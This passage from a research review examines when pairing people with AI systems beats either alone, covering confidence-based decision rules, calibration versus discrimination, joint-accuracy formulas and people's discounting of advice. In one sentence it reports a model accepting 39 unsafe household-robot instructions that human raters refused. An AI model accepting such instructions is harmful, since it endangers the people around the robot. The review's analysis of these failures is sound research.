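4. Add 2 cases in which the truth is "yes" and the person is certain of it. The AI can't tell these from the first 3, and so says "no" with 60% confidence in all 5.
5. Both parties are now perfectly calibrated. Of the 32 cases, the rule gets 29 right, the person 29 and the AI 30.
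6. Make another 32 cases with the roles of the person and the AI swapped. Over all 64 cases, each party gets 59 right and the rule gets 58.

The same method works for any rule that doesn't always follow one party. Such a rule must go against the person for some combination of probabilities and against the AI for another. Peng and colleagues build a set of cases around each combination and join the two sets. The 35 cases above have a similar structure, but the two halves overlap and neither party is ever certain.

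Certainty is the one exception. If a perfectly calibrated party is 100% sure, it is never wrong, so the pair can always take its answer. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party normally decide and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes. Even 95% confidence isn't enough for a guarantee, because those answers might be wrong every time the other party disagrees. In practice, nobody is perfectly calibrated at 100%, so a hospital that used this exception would have to check how often "certain" answers are wrong.

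The theorem guarantees only that the maximum-confidence rule does worse than both parties on some set of cases. Such cases may be rare, and Koriat's pairs gained from the rule on two ordinary samples of questions. Still, the theorem means that calibration doesn't guarantee that two parties will be safe under a fixed rule on every task.

Changing the assumptions can also change the result. If the pair tosses a coin to decide whose answer to take, its expected accuracy is the average of the two parties' accuracies, so it can't be lower than the weaker party's or higher than the better party's. Peng and colleagues note that if the pair gives a probability instead of a yes or no, and the score is the squared distance from the truth, averaging the two parties' probabilities never scores worse than the worse party. They leave open what happens with more than two possible answers, or when some patterns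 of cases can't occur.

### Knowing how the errors are related

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which other methods of combining judgments succeed. One is that the parties make their errors independently, as in Condorcet's jury theorem about majority votes. The other is that someone has learned from past cases how the parties' answers and errors are related. For example, someone with records like the 35 cases would know to answer "no" whenever the parties disagree and "yes" whenever they agree on "no", which would make all 35 answers right. Learning this requires records in which both parties judged the same cases and the truth later came out. Separate accuracy figures for the doctor and the AI wouldn't be enough.

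Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study what a person can do with only partial knowledge of this kind. In their main model, a person estimates a quantity, such as the effect of an experiment, and sees an AI's estimate of it. The person can compare many of the AI's estimates with their own, but doesn't know exactly how well the AI's estimates track the truth. They ask whether the person can use the AI in a way that never does worse than ignoring it and sometimes does better.

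The answer depends on whether their errors go together. If the AI's estimates have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth, and its errors are unrelated or negatively related to the person's, the person can always gain. They do this by giving a small weight to the part of the AI's estimate that they couldn't have predicted from their own. If the errors may be positively related, a guaranteed gain from giving the AI positive weight is possible only when

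γ < δ × (noise in the person's estimates / total variation in the person's estimates)

Here γ is the highest covariance (a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together) that the person thinks the two errors could have, and δ is the lowest covariance that the AI's estimates could have with the truth. If a quarter of the variation in a person's estimates is noise, γ must be less than a quarter of δ for the guarantee to hold. For an expert whose estimates contain hardly any noise, the limit on γ is close to zero, so even a slight covariance between the errors removes the guarantee.

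Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and language models and found that their errors were positively related. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't consistently remove it. Their standard is whether the person does better with the model than alone. Complementarity is harder to achieve because the pair must do better than its better party, so shared errors are at least as much of a problem there.

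### Trying the rule with an AI

Nguyen and colleagues tested the maximum-confidence rule in a simulation of remote-controlled robots. On each of 100 trials, a person drove two robots through a narrow doorway and judged which responded with less delay. The simulator made the difference in delay smaller after two right answers in a row and larger after a wrong one, which kept people at around 70% accuracy. The person gave an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 4, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could revise their own. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 80, after excluding those who scored below 65% or gave the same rating on almost every trial.

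The researchers simulated the AI by fixing its accuracy at 70% and drawing its confidence ratings from those of 100 people who had done the task earlier. One version used ratings from people with an AUC of at least 0.65, and the other from people with an AUC of at most 0.55. Nguyen and colleagues call these AIs "well-calibrated" and "poorly-calibrated", but the two differ in discrimination, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when confidence is too high or too low overall.

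Under the rule, pairs were right 74.95% of the time with the good discriminator and 70.47% of the time with the poor one. Both AIs were equally accurate, so the difference of about 4.5 points came from their confidence ratings.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared ways of settling disagreements. Taking the more confident party's answer did better than letting the person decide after seeing the AI's answer, and better than using a program that learned from experience which party to favour. That program had little to learn in this experiment, because the person and the AI were about equally accurate by design. A track record would be more useful when one party is much more accurate than the other.

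With the good discriminator, Nguyen and colleagues report accuracies of 64.28% for the rule and 60.24% for the person's decision, but they don't explain why the rule's figure is so far below 74.95%. The two lower figures may cover only the trials on which the person and the AI disagreed. If each were right on 70% of trials and they erred independently, both would be right on 49% of trials and they would disagree on 42%. If the rule were right on 64.28% of those disagreements, it would be right on 76% of all trials, close to the reported 74.95%.

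When the researchers virtually paired the poorly discriminating AI with every participant, much as Koriat had paired people, the rule didn't beat the better party. They report that the better party was slightly ahead, with |t| = 1.15 and p < 0.001. These numbers are inconsistent, since a t of 1.15 with a sample this large gives a p of about 0.25. Unless the t is a misprint, the rule and the better party did not differ reliably. The researchers blame the AI's high confidence in its wrong answers, which led the rule to choose them over people's correct ones.

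This was a favourable test for the rule in some ways. The parties were about equally accurate, and they used the same four-point scale similarly because the AI's ratings came from people. The AI's confidence was also a random draw from earlier ratings at the same level of difficulty, so a robot's misleading movements couldn't raise both the person's and the AI's confidence in the same wrong answer. A language model that answers real questions might share people's misconceptions and use the confidence scale differently.

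Results with language models have been less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined the answers of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with those of people without special expertise. The questions covered areas such as science, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers first adjusted both sides' confidence to match their accuracy on other questions. One version of the rule then used the people's answer only if the AI's confidence was below both theirs and a set threshold. It scored 69.3%, or about four more right answers than the AI alone.

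The AI was much more accurate than people, so combining their answers could gain little. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. When exactly one side was right, it was the AI about three times in four. Choosing by confidence had to be right more often than that to beat always taking the AI's answer, and confidence wasn't informative enough. On the deception questions, the AUC of the AI's confidence was about 0.5, no better than chance.

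Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks on which people and models were much closer in accuracy. On 3,163 test questions, committees of three people were right 64.6% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 67.0%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 64.9%. People's errors were also less correlated with the models' errors (0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (0.60). Someone who always knew whether to follow the committee or the model would have scored 79.1% with Sonnet and 78.1% with Gemini.

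The maximum-confidence rule fell far short of this. In this version, each side's confidence was the number of matching answers among the three people or among five answers sampled from the model. The rule scored 67.9% with Sonnet and 65.7% with Gemini, a gain of 0.9 points over each model alone. The gains depended on the task. With Sonnet, the rule gained 4.6 points on factual questions that required a web search but lost a point when judging which of two AI replies a user had preferred.

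Shi and colleagues also tried other confidence measures, adjustments and ways of choosing a side, 260 combinations in all across the datasets. Even with the best method for each combination, the pairs averaged 0.3 points below the better side on each dataset. Adjusting confidence to match accuracy improved calibration but did not reliably improve discrimination.

Some of the rule's failures resemble those in Koriat's experiments, because a wrong answer can also be consistent. In a set of logic puzzles, the rule wrongly preferred the people to Sonnet six times. In five of these, two of the three people had given the same wrong answer, "unknown, unknown, unknown", while Sonnet's answer was right but varied more from sample to sample. The rule also wrongly preferred Sonnet on 39 unsafe instructions for household robots. Sonnet accepted these in all five samples, while all three people refused.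 Both sides had the highest possible confidence, and the researchers had set ties to go to the AI, so the rule chose Sonnet's answer.

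## Calibration, discrimination and what each is worth to a pair

The maximum-confidence rule compares the two parties' confidences without adjusting them. A doctor who knows the AI's record can do better by looking up how often the AI was right when it was this confident, comparing that with how often she is right herself, and going with whichever is higher. Li and Steyvers worked out how accurate a pair would be if the person did this perfectly. That accuracy depends on the AI's discrimination but not on its calibration.

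### A formula for joint accuracy

In the simplest version of their model, the person has the same chance c of being right on every case, and knows it. The AI is right with probability θ, and its confidence tends to be higher when it is right. The derivation uses the logit of a probability, the logarithm of its odds: logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). The logit is 0 at 50%, about 0.4 at 60% and 2.2 at 90%.

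1. Put the AI's confidence on the logit scale. Li and Steyvers assume that it follows one bell curve when the AI is right, with mean μ₁, and another when it is wrong, with a lower mean μ₀. Both curves have the same standard deviation σ.
2. The gap between the curves, in standard deviations, is d = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ. This measures discrimination, and it converts to the AUC by AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, and a d of 3.3 gives 0.99.
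3. Let z be the distance of a given confidence from the midpoint between the two means, again in standard deviations. By Bayes' rule, the chance p that this answer is right follows from logit p = logit θ + d × z.
4. The person should take the AI's answer when p is at least c. The threshold is therefore z = (logit c − logit θ)/d.
5. The z of the AI's right answers averages d/2, and that of its wrong answers averages −d/2. So a share Φ(r) of its right answers falls below the threshold, and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong ones, where r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2.
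6. Below the threshold, the person keeps their own answer and is right with probability c. Above it, the pair is right whenever the AI is. Together this gives

joint accuracy = c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

Suppose the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 66% of the time, and the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.76. In 100 cases, about 15 of the AI's 66 right answers and 20 of its 34 wrong ones fall below the confidence threshold. The person decides those 35 cases alone and gets 21 right. In the other 65 they take the AI's answer, which is right 51 times. The pair is therefore right 72% of the time, 6 percentage points more than the AI alone.

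The same person would do as follows with other AIs:

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 72% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 77% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 84% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 80% |

When the AUC is 0.5, d is zero and the formula does not apply. Confidence then carries no information, so the best policy is to always follow the more accurate party.

### Trading accuracy for discrimination

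The AI in the last row is less accurate than the person it advises, but the pair reaches 80% accuracy. An AI with an AUC of 0.76 would have to be right about 77% of the time to be as useful. Li and Steyvers call a case like this, where the less accurate AI makes the better partner, an "inversion scenario".

Extra AI accuracy adds less to joint accuracy when the AI discriminates well, because the person can anticipate its mistakes. If discrimination were perfect, the person would take over on exactly the cases the AI gets wrong, and joint accuracy would be θ + (1 − θ)c, where θ is the AI's accuracy and c is the person's. With a person who is right 60% of the time, each extra point of AI accuracy would then add only 0.4 points, since the person would already have gotten 60% of those cases right. If the AI has no discrimination and the person always follows it, each extra point of AI accuracy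 adds a full point.

An AUC of 0.99 is well beyond what language models have shown on ordinary questions. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. Their AUCs ran from 0.498, which is no better than chance, to 0.806. Within a more realistic range, raising the AUC helps less but is still worthwhile. For the person at 60% accuracy and the AI at 66%, raising it from 0.65 to 0.80 lifts joint accuracy from 69% to 74%. If the AUC stayed at 0.65, the AI's accuracy would have to rise to about 73% to produce the same gain.

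The trade also depends on the two parties having fairly similar accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the AUC of 0.806, got 95.1% of Cacioli's questions right. According to the formula, a person who gets 60% right would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to that. Even when the model is unsure, it is usually more likely to be right than the person. Li and Steyvers point out that when the person is only guessing, only the AI's accuracy matters.

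Accuracy and discrimination also tend to rise together. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC across 102 variants of open language models on a reading-comprehension test, probably in part because AUC depends on difficulty. A few Llama variants combined low accuracy with a high AUC, but the most accurate model will usually discriminate well too.

### What calibration is for

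The means μ₁ and μ₀ enter the formula only through d. If an AI inflates every confidence by the same amount on the logit scale, both means rise equally and d doesn't change, so the person raises the threshold to compensate. A listener who knows how the AI's numbers map to accuracy can undo any consistent distortion in this way.

The flat AI and the brash AI from the first section each get seven scans in ten right. A doctor who is right 60% of the time can do no better than 70% with the flat AI, despite its perfect calibration. With the brash AI, if she knows that it states 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong, she can accept its seven right answers and read the other three scans herself, for an average of 88%. If she doesn't know this pattern, she always follows the AI because its stated confidence is at least 90% on every scan, and she gets 70%.

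Calibration matters to a listener who takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. If the AI is well calibrated, that listener sets the right threshold without knowing the AI's record and reaches the highest joint accuracy the formula allows. If it isn't, the loss depends on the kind of distortion. Suppose the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 66%, with an AUC of 0.76, and the AI triples the odds on every answer, so that it gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 75% of the time. A person who believes these numbers follows the AI too often, and joint accuracy drops from 72% to 69%. If the AI instead divides the odds by three, the person follows it too rarely, and joint accuracy drops to 68%. Both results are still better than either party alone.

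The pair does worse when the AI is less accurate than the person and has no discrimination. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time, and an AI always reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. If the person takes the 90% at face value, it exceeds their own 75% on every case, so they always follow the AI and the pair scores 60%, 15 points below the person alone. An informed listener would ignore this AI and stay at 75%.

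In that example the pair does as badly as the AI but no worse. It takes a different distortion to fall below both parties. Here is an AI that is right in 70 cases out of 100, with a person who is right 75% of the time in both groups of cases and says so:

| AI's stated confidence | Cases | AI right | Person right | Pair right at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 16 | 30 | 16 (follows the AI) |
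| 60% | 60 | 54 | 45 | 45 (keeps own answer) |
| All | 100 | 70 | 75 | 61 |

The pair scores 61%, which is 9 points below the AI and 14 below the person. Yet the AI's confidence is quite informative. Its AUC is about 0.21, and a listener who knew to read it backwards would keep their own answer in the 40 cases and follow the AI in the 60. That pair would score 84%. (People can partly learn to do this from feedback, as Li and Steyvers (2026) found in *Learning to Trust*, though many don't manage it.)

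If a person is equally accurate on every case, the AI's overconfidence alone can't make the pair less accurate than both the person and the AI working alone. The pair does worse than the person only if the AI answers that the person accepts are less accurate than the person's own. It does worse than the AI only if the AI answers that the person rejects are more accurate than the person's own. If both are true, the rejected answers must be more accurate than the accepted ones, which means the AI is right more often when it expresses less confidence.

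AI researchers have often assumed in their models that the listener takes stated confidence at face value. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modeled a user who trusts the AI's stated confidence and either accepts its answer or solves the problem alone. A right decision adds 1 to the user's payoff, a wrong one subtracts β, and solving alone subtracts λ for the effort. A user with accuracy a should then accept whenever the AI's confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β), so the more effort solving takes, the lower the threshold.

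They retrained classifiers to maximise the pair's expected payoff under this policy, often at the expense of the AI's accuracy. The measure they optimised gives more credit for right answers when the classifier is more confident, and by that measure most of the retrained classifiers were better partners. But when they counted only whether decisions were right and what they cost, the retrained classifiers did worse on all four real datasets, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths. Their argument that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate is sound, but the results on those four datasets don't support it.

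### Five AIs and 110 people

Li and Steyvers tested their own version of the claim on people. Participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots, with 150 dots in one colour and 100 in each of three others, and judged which colour was the most common. They gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could revise their own. The correct answer appeared after each of the 100 trials.

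Each person worked with one of five AIs, whose accuracy and AUC the researchers had fixed in advance. In the "formula" column below, c is each group's average accuracy before advice.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | Formula | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
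| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Among the four AIs that were right 66% of the time, better discrimination led to more accurate final answers. It also made complementarity more likely and increased the gain over the better party. When the AI's AUC was 0.5, people's final answers were about as accurate as the AI's, and when it was 0.99, they were 12 points more accurate.

The inversion also appeared. People who worked with the AI that was right 55% of the time did significantly better than those who worked with the more accurate AIs with AUCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89. They also did as well as people whose AI had the same AUC but was 11 percentage points more accurate. The second result is weaker evidence, because each group had only 21 to 23 people and the formula predicts a gap of 4 points.

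People's accuracy came surprisingly close to what the formula gives, but the formula isn't a strict upper limit for them. It assumes that a person is equally likely to be right on every trial, whereas people find some trials easier than others and have some idea which. Li and Steyvers derive a longer formula for a person whose confidence varies, and an ideal person who used that information could do better than the figures in the table. So these participants probably fell further short of the best possible accuracy than the table suggests.

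### When the assumptions fail

The formula describes an ideal listener who knows exactly how often the AI is right at each confidence level. The people in the dot experiment had 100 trials with immediate feedback to learn this, and the AI behaved the same way throughout. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer, and the hospital may have replaced the AI by then. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should supply measures of their own discrimination to help users decide when to trust them. That would tell the doctor whether to pay attention to the AI's confidence. But she would still need to know how often the AI is right at each confidence level, since an AUC of 0.76 is compatible with a "90%" that is right half the time.

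The mapping from confidence to accuracy can also change with the subject, and then no single correction works. Shi and colleagues adjusted models' confidence to fit their accuracy over a mixture of tasks. This reduced expected calibration error to between 4 and 9 points across the mixture, but it was still 14 to 18 points within a single task. Discrimination also varies by subject. In Cacioli's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied and professional questions and 0.49 on natural science. Cacioli warns that most of these subject profiles are too noisy to rely on, though this gap was too large to be chance. Someone who had learned to trust the model's confidence on legal questions would be misled on chemistry.

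This uncertainty limits what even a perfectly rational person can gain from an AI's estimates. Byun and Wilder prove that someone who knows exactly how the estimates relate to the truth can gain from any new information in them. Their limit on shared errors applies only to someone who is unsure of that relation.

The person must also know how often they are right. In the example with 72% joint accuracy, the person is right 60% of the time and sets the threshold accordingly. If they believe they are right 80% of the time, they reject too many of the AI's good answers and joint accuracy falls to 69%. If they believe they are right 90% of the time, it falls to 64%, which is lower than the AI's accuracy alone. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) estimates that people would use an AI's recommendations much better if someone could raise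 or lower their self-confidence to suit each case, but notes that nobody has that much control over it.

The formula's most damaging assumption is probably that the two parties err independently. It has a person being right 60% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, but in practice, hard cases are often hard for both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of all 3,957 of Shi and colleagues' questions. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% overall, but on only 37% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. Someone who always knew whether to follow the committee or Sonnet would have scored 78%, compared with 87% if the errors had been independent.

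Shared errors have just as large an effect on how much confidence can improve joint accuracy. The AUC of Sonnet's stated confidence was 0.73 on the questions where the researchers could measure it. With this AUC and independent errors, the formula predicts a joint accuracy of about 72%. In the data, however, people's accuracy was 76% where Sonnet was right and 37% where it was wrong, and with these figures the best threshold gives about 69%. Shared errors therefore remove roughly half of the gain over Sonnet alone. The overlap can be greater than this. Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between people's and language models' errors on one set of forecasting questions, though only 0.22 when both predicted the results of social science experiments.

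Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, checked their theory against real errors by forming 4,000 virtual pairs of people and image classifiers that had labelled the same distorted photographs. A program replaced each party's stated confidence with its actual accuracy at that level of confidence, then took the answer with the higher figure. The pairs' joint accuracies correlated at 0.92 with the theory's predictions, though a correlation this high mostly means that the theory ranks good and bad pairs correctly. The program was also tested on the same photographs from which it had learned the accuracy at each confidence level. Even with that advantage, the AI's discrimination had only about half the predicted effect on joint accuracy (a regression coefficient of 0.07 instead of 0.15). A likely reason is that photographs blurred enough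 to make the classifier unsure were often hard for the person too.

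## Why people give advice too little weight

An ideal listener follows the AI whenever its answer is more likely to be right than their own, but most people give advice less weight than that. In experiments with numerical estimates, people move their answer a little over a third of the way towards the advice on average, even when they have no reason to think the adviser is worse than they are. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and had measured it in dozens of experiments with human advisers before chatbots became common.

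### The judge-advisor experiment

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used a simple version of the design. He asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again with their own first answer and that of a randomly chosen earlier student, and gave a final answer. They earned a bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. Nobody told them the correct dates during the study.

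The weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the advice and their first answer:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a student is asked when the Suez Canal opened. She first answers 1905, sees the advice 1830 and settles on 1885. She has moved 20 of the 75 years between her first answer and the advice, so she gave the advice a weight of 20/75, or 0.27. Ignoring the advice would give a weight of 0, and adopting it would give 1. The canal opened in 1869, so the best weight on this question was 36/75, or 0.48.

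Yaniv's students also gave advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than 0.5 on average. Yet their advisers were slightly more accurate, with an average error of about 50 years compared with the students' 56. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had already found that participants could tell good advisers from poor ones but discounted advice from both. An adviser's reputation formed quickly and was easier to lose than to gain.

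Across 346 measurements from 129 datasets with 17,296 people, people give advice an average weight of 39%. The average is 32% when experimenters describe the adviser as low in quality, 37% when the description is neutral, and 48% when they describe the adviser as high in quality. The gap between 32% and 37% is too small to be reliable. All these averages may be a little too high, because experiments that found low weights seem to have been less likely to be published.

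### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

How far people move toward advice varies widely around the average of 37%. In Yaniv's experiment, 58% of final answers had a weight of about 0.3 or less, 22% had about 0.7 or more, and only 20% fell in between.

In Himmelstein's (2022) model, people first decide whether to decline advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move. When he reanalysed earlier experiments, the weights people gave advice in each had three peaks, at 0 (declining), at 1 (adopting) and somewhere between. When the same model was fitted to more than 100,000 judgments from 49 experiments, compromise was the most common response overall, and people seldom adopted advice completely. But the mix varied a great deal, and in some experiments people declined advice more often than they compromised.

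### How much weight would be right

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the best weight from the two parties' error variances. A party's error variance is the average squared distance between its estimates and the truth. If neither party tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent and follow bell curves, then

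best weight of advice = σ²_person / (σ²_person + σ²_adviser)

The less accurate the person is, the more weight the advice should get. Two equally accurate parties should simply average their estimates.

Say a doctor and an AI both estimate the width of a tumour. The doctor's errors have a standard deviation of 2 mm and the AI's of 1 mm, so their error variances are 4 and 1. The best weight for the AI's estimate is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. For any weight w, the variance of the combined estimate is

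(1 − w)² × 4 + w² × 1

| Weight on the AI | Error variance | Compared with each party alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | Same as the doctor |
| 37% | 1.72 | Better than the doctor, worse than the AI |
| 50% | 1.25 | Better than the doctor, worse than the AI |
| 60% | 1.00 | Same as the AI |
| 80% | 0.80 | Better than both |
| 100% | 1.00 | Same as the AI |

The pair achieves complementarity only if the doctor gives the AI more than 60% but less than 100% of the weight. At the typical 37%, she cuts her error variance by more than half, but she would do better by copying the AI. A weight of 37% would be right if the AI's error variance were 1.7 times hers, but it is only a quarter of hers.

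Discounting advice reduces accuracy much less when the two parties are about equally accurate. If both had an error variance of 1, a 37% weight on advice would give a variance of 0.53, only slightly worse than the 0.50 from a plain average. In Yaniv's results, students discounted advice heavily, yet their average error still fell from 56.2 to 44.8 years, which was also lower than their advisers' average. Yaniv calculated that raising every weight by 0.17, the gap between the average weight and the average best weight, would have reduced the remaining error by only 3% to 6%.

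According to the formula, a person who gives advice 37% weight is less accurate than the adviser alone once the adviser's error variance is less than about 46% of their own. That may be rare when one student advises another, but it is possible when an AI advises a person. The result is worse if the 37% is an average of cases where people adopt the advice and cases where they ignore it. A doctor who copies the AI on a random 37% of tumours and ignores it on the rest has an error variance of 2.89, instead of the 1.72 she would have if she gave it 37% weight on every tumour, because she never combines the two estimates in a way that lets their errors cancel.

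### Why a fixed weight can't be worse than both

Suppose the doctor gives the AI the same weight w on every tumour. Her final error on each one is then (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the AI's. If both guess too high, or both too low, the final error lies between the two. If they err in opposite directions, the errors partly cancel. The average size of the final errors is therefore at most

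(1 − w) × doctor's average error + w × AI's average error

which can't be larger than the worse party's average error. This holds for any fixed weight from 0 to 1, even if the parties share errors or both tend to guess too high. Discounting can cost the pair its gain over the better party, but on its own it can't make the pair worse than both.

The argument fails if the weight changes from case to case. For example, a doctor and an AI might each measure two tumours. The doctor is exactly right on the first and 10 mm off on the second, and the reverse is true of the AI. Each has an average error of 5 mm, and no fixed weight on the AI's answers can do worse than that. But if the doctor follows the AI on the first tumour and ignores it on the second, her average error is 10 mm. This happens only if something misleads her about when to listen to the AI, which a constant discount doesn't do.

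However, giving advice a constant weight can also increase error. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people predicted demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm and sometimes knew something useful that the algorithm didn't. They gave the algorithm much the same weight either way, which was too much when their own information was valuable and too little when it wasn't. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Showing people which information the algorithm had used reduced the error by 25%.

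A pair can't average yes-or-no answers, so when the doctor and the AI disagree, the doctor has to choose one. If the doctor follows the AI on a random 37% of their disagreements over the 100 lung scans, the pair can expect to get 73.7 right. Whatever the percentage, choosing at random gives an expected score between the doctor's 70 and the AI's 80.

### Reasons, self-regard and caution

Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they know why they gave their own answer but see only the adviser's number. This would also explain why the more knowledgeable half of Yaniv's students gave advice less weight than the other half (0.20 against 0.33), since people who know more can recall more reasons for their answers.

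In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested whether people weigh answers by the reasons behind them. They asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them each of their answers beside somebody else's. On one question, they labelled the participant's own answer as the other person's and an arbitrary number as the participant's. People who weigh answers by reasons should have preferred the supposed advice, because it was the only answer they had ever had reasons for. The 76 people who didn't report noticing the swap favoured the number labelled as theirs.

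In three further experiments, people also favoured whichever answer they believed was their own. Time pressure didn't reduce their discounting of advice, which suggests they weren't inventing reasons for their answer on the spot, since that should be harder in a hurry.

A missing explanation may not be the main reason people give advice too little weight. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, saw an AI's recommended portfolio and then revised their own. Half also read a short rationale, which made no detectable difference to how closely they followed the recommendation.

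Longer explanations may lead people to give advice more weight. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a text conversation with an AI to a hint that only named an answer. When people had confidently answered a question correctly, they switched to the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a hint. A conversation offers more than reasons, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference. The result also shows that giving advice more weight doesn't help when the advice is bad.

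People may also discount advice because they overrate themselves. Trouche and colleagues cite work by Soll and Mannes, whose participants did overrate themselves relative to their advisers, but still discounted advice after the researchers accounted for this. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Across two experiments, 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They then received advice from seven artificial advisers, which differed in accuracy and in how they expressed confidence, and could revise their judgment. The researchers compared each revision with the best one possible given everything the person knew.

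People adjusted to the different advisers, but still gave their own judgments and confidence too much weight. They did so even in the second experiment, where the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were, so not knowing who is better can't be the whole explanation. Zonca and colleagues found that people also had trouble using what they knew about an adviser in general to adjust correctly on a particular trial. They missed more of the possible gain when the adviser was better, as the tumour example would suggest.

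If people adjust too little for an adviser's quality, that might also reconcile these results with Bang's experiments, in which stronger partners gave weaker ones too *much* weight. People give supposedly poor advisers a weight of 32%, which is right if the adviser's error variance is about twice their own, but too much if the adviser is even worse.

Another explanation is that discounting advice is a sensible default. Outside the laboratory, advisers have their own interests and may mislead, so people who trust their own judgment first are harder to exploit. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people evolved this caution and relax it when they have evidence that an adviser is honest and competent, or when they hear good arguments.

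*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* describes an experiment in which people estimated the dates of events with help from two advisers. A computer generated both advisers' answers in the same way but introduced one as always giving the best advice it could and the other as sometimes trying to mislead. Even when people rated advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first adviser and only 0.48 if it came from the second. The comparison covered just 15 people, but an earlier run of the same design gave the same result.

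Their final answers were also a real example of a pair whose accuracy fell between that of its two members. The first answers were off by 19 years on average, the advice by 8 and the final answers by 11.

That experiment shows that people become more cautious when warned, but not that caution explains why they discount advisers they haven't been warned about. Zonca and colleagues avoided giving their artificial advisers any intentions, and people still discounted their advice. If caution is the cause, it must be a habit that people keep even where it serves no purpose, which makes the explanation hard to test.

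People seem to discount advice more when they already have an answer of their own. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people who hadn't first formed an opinion weighed other people's opinions with little bias. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting number, could explain the difference. Trouche and colleagues doubt that it is the full explanation, because anchors usually lose their effect quickly, while people still discount advice after doing several other tasks in between.

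### How sure people are of their own answer

People discount advice more when they are more confident in their first answer and when they trust the adviser less. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reported an average weight of advice of 0.24 in its first study and found both of these effects in later studies.

Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations with an AI. Their participants answered 30 two-option reasoning questions, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first two experiments, the last conversation was about the question each person felt least sure of, with an average confidence of just over 20, and participants ended up agreeing with the AI 84% of the time. In the third experiment, the last conversation was about the correct answer each person felt most sure of, with an average confidence of 95,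 and participants ended up agreeing with the AI 42% of the time. A fourth experiment used only questions people felt fairly sure about, and each extra 10 points of confidence still lowered the odds that the adviser would persuade them by about a fifth.

This is reasonable behaviour for a person whose confidence has good discrimination, since they then hold on to the answers that are most likely to be right. It is harmful on questions like Koriat's, where most people are wrong and the wrong answer feels obvious. Someone who is certain that Sydney is Australia's capital will dismiss an adviser who says Canberra, and will be more open to advice on questions where they needed it less. The weight then varies with confidence in the wrong direction, so the guarantee for a fixed weight no longer applies. (The adviser's confidence affects the weight too.)

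### Whether people discount an AI more than a person

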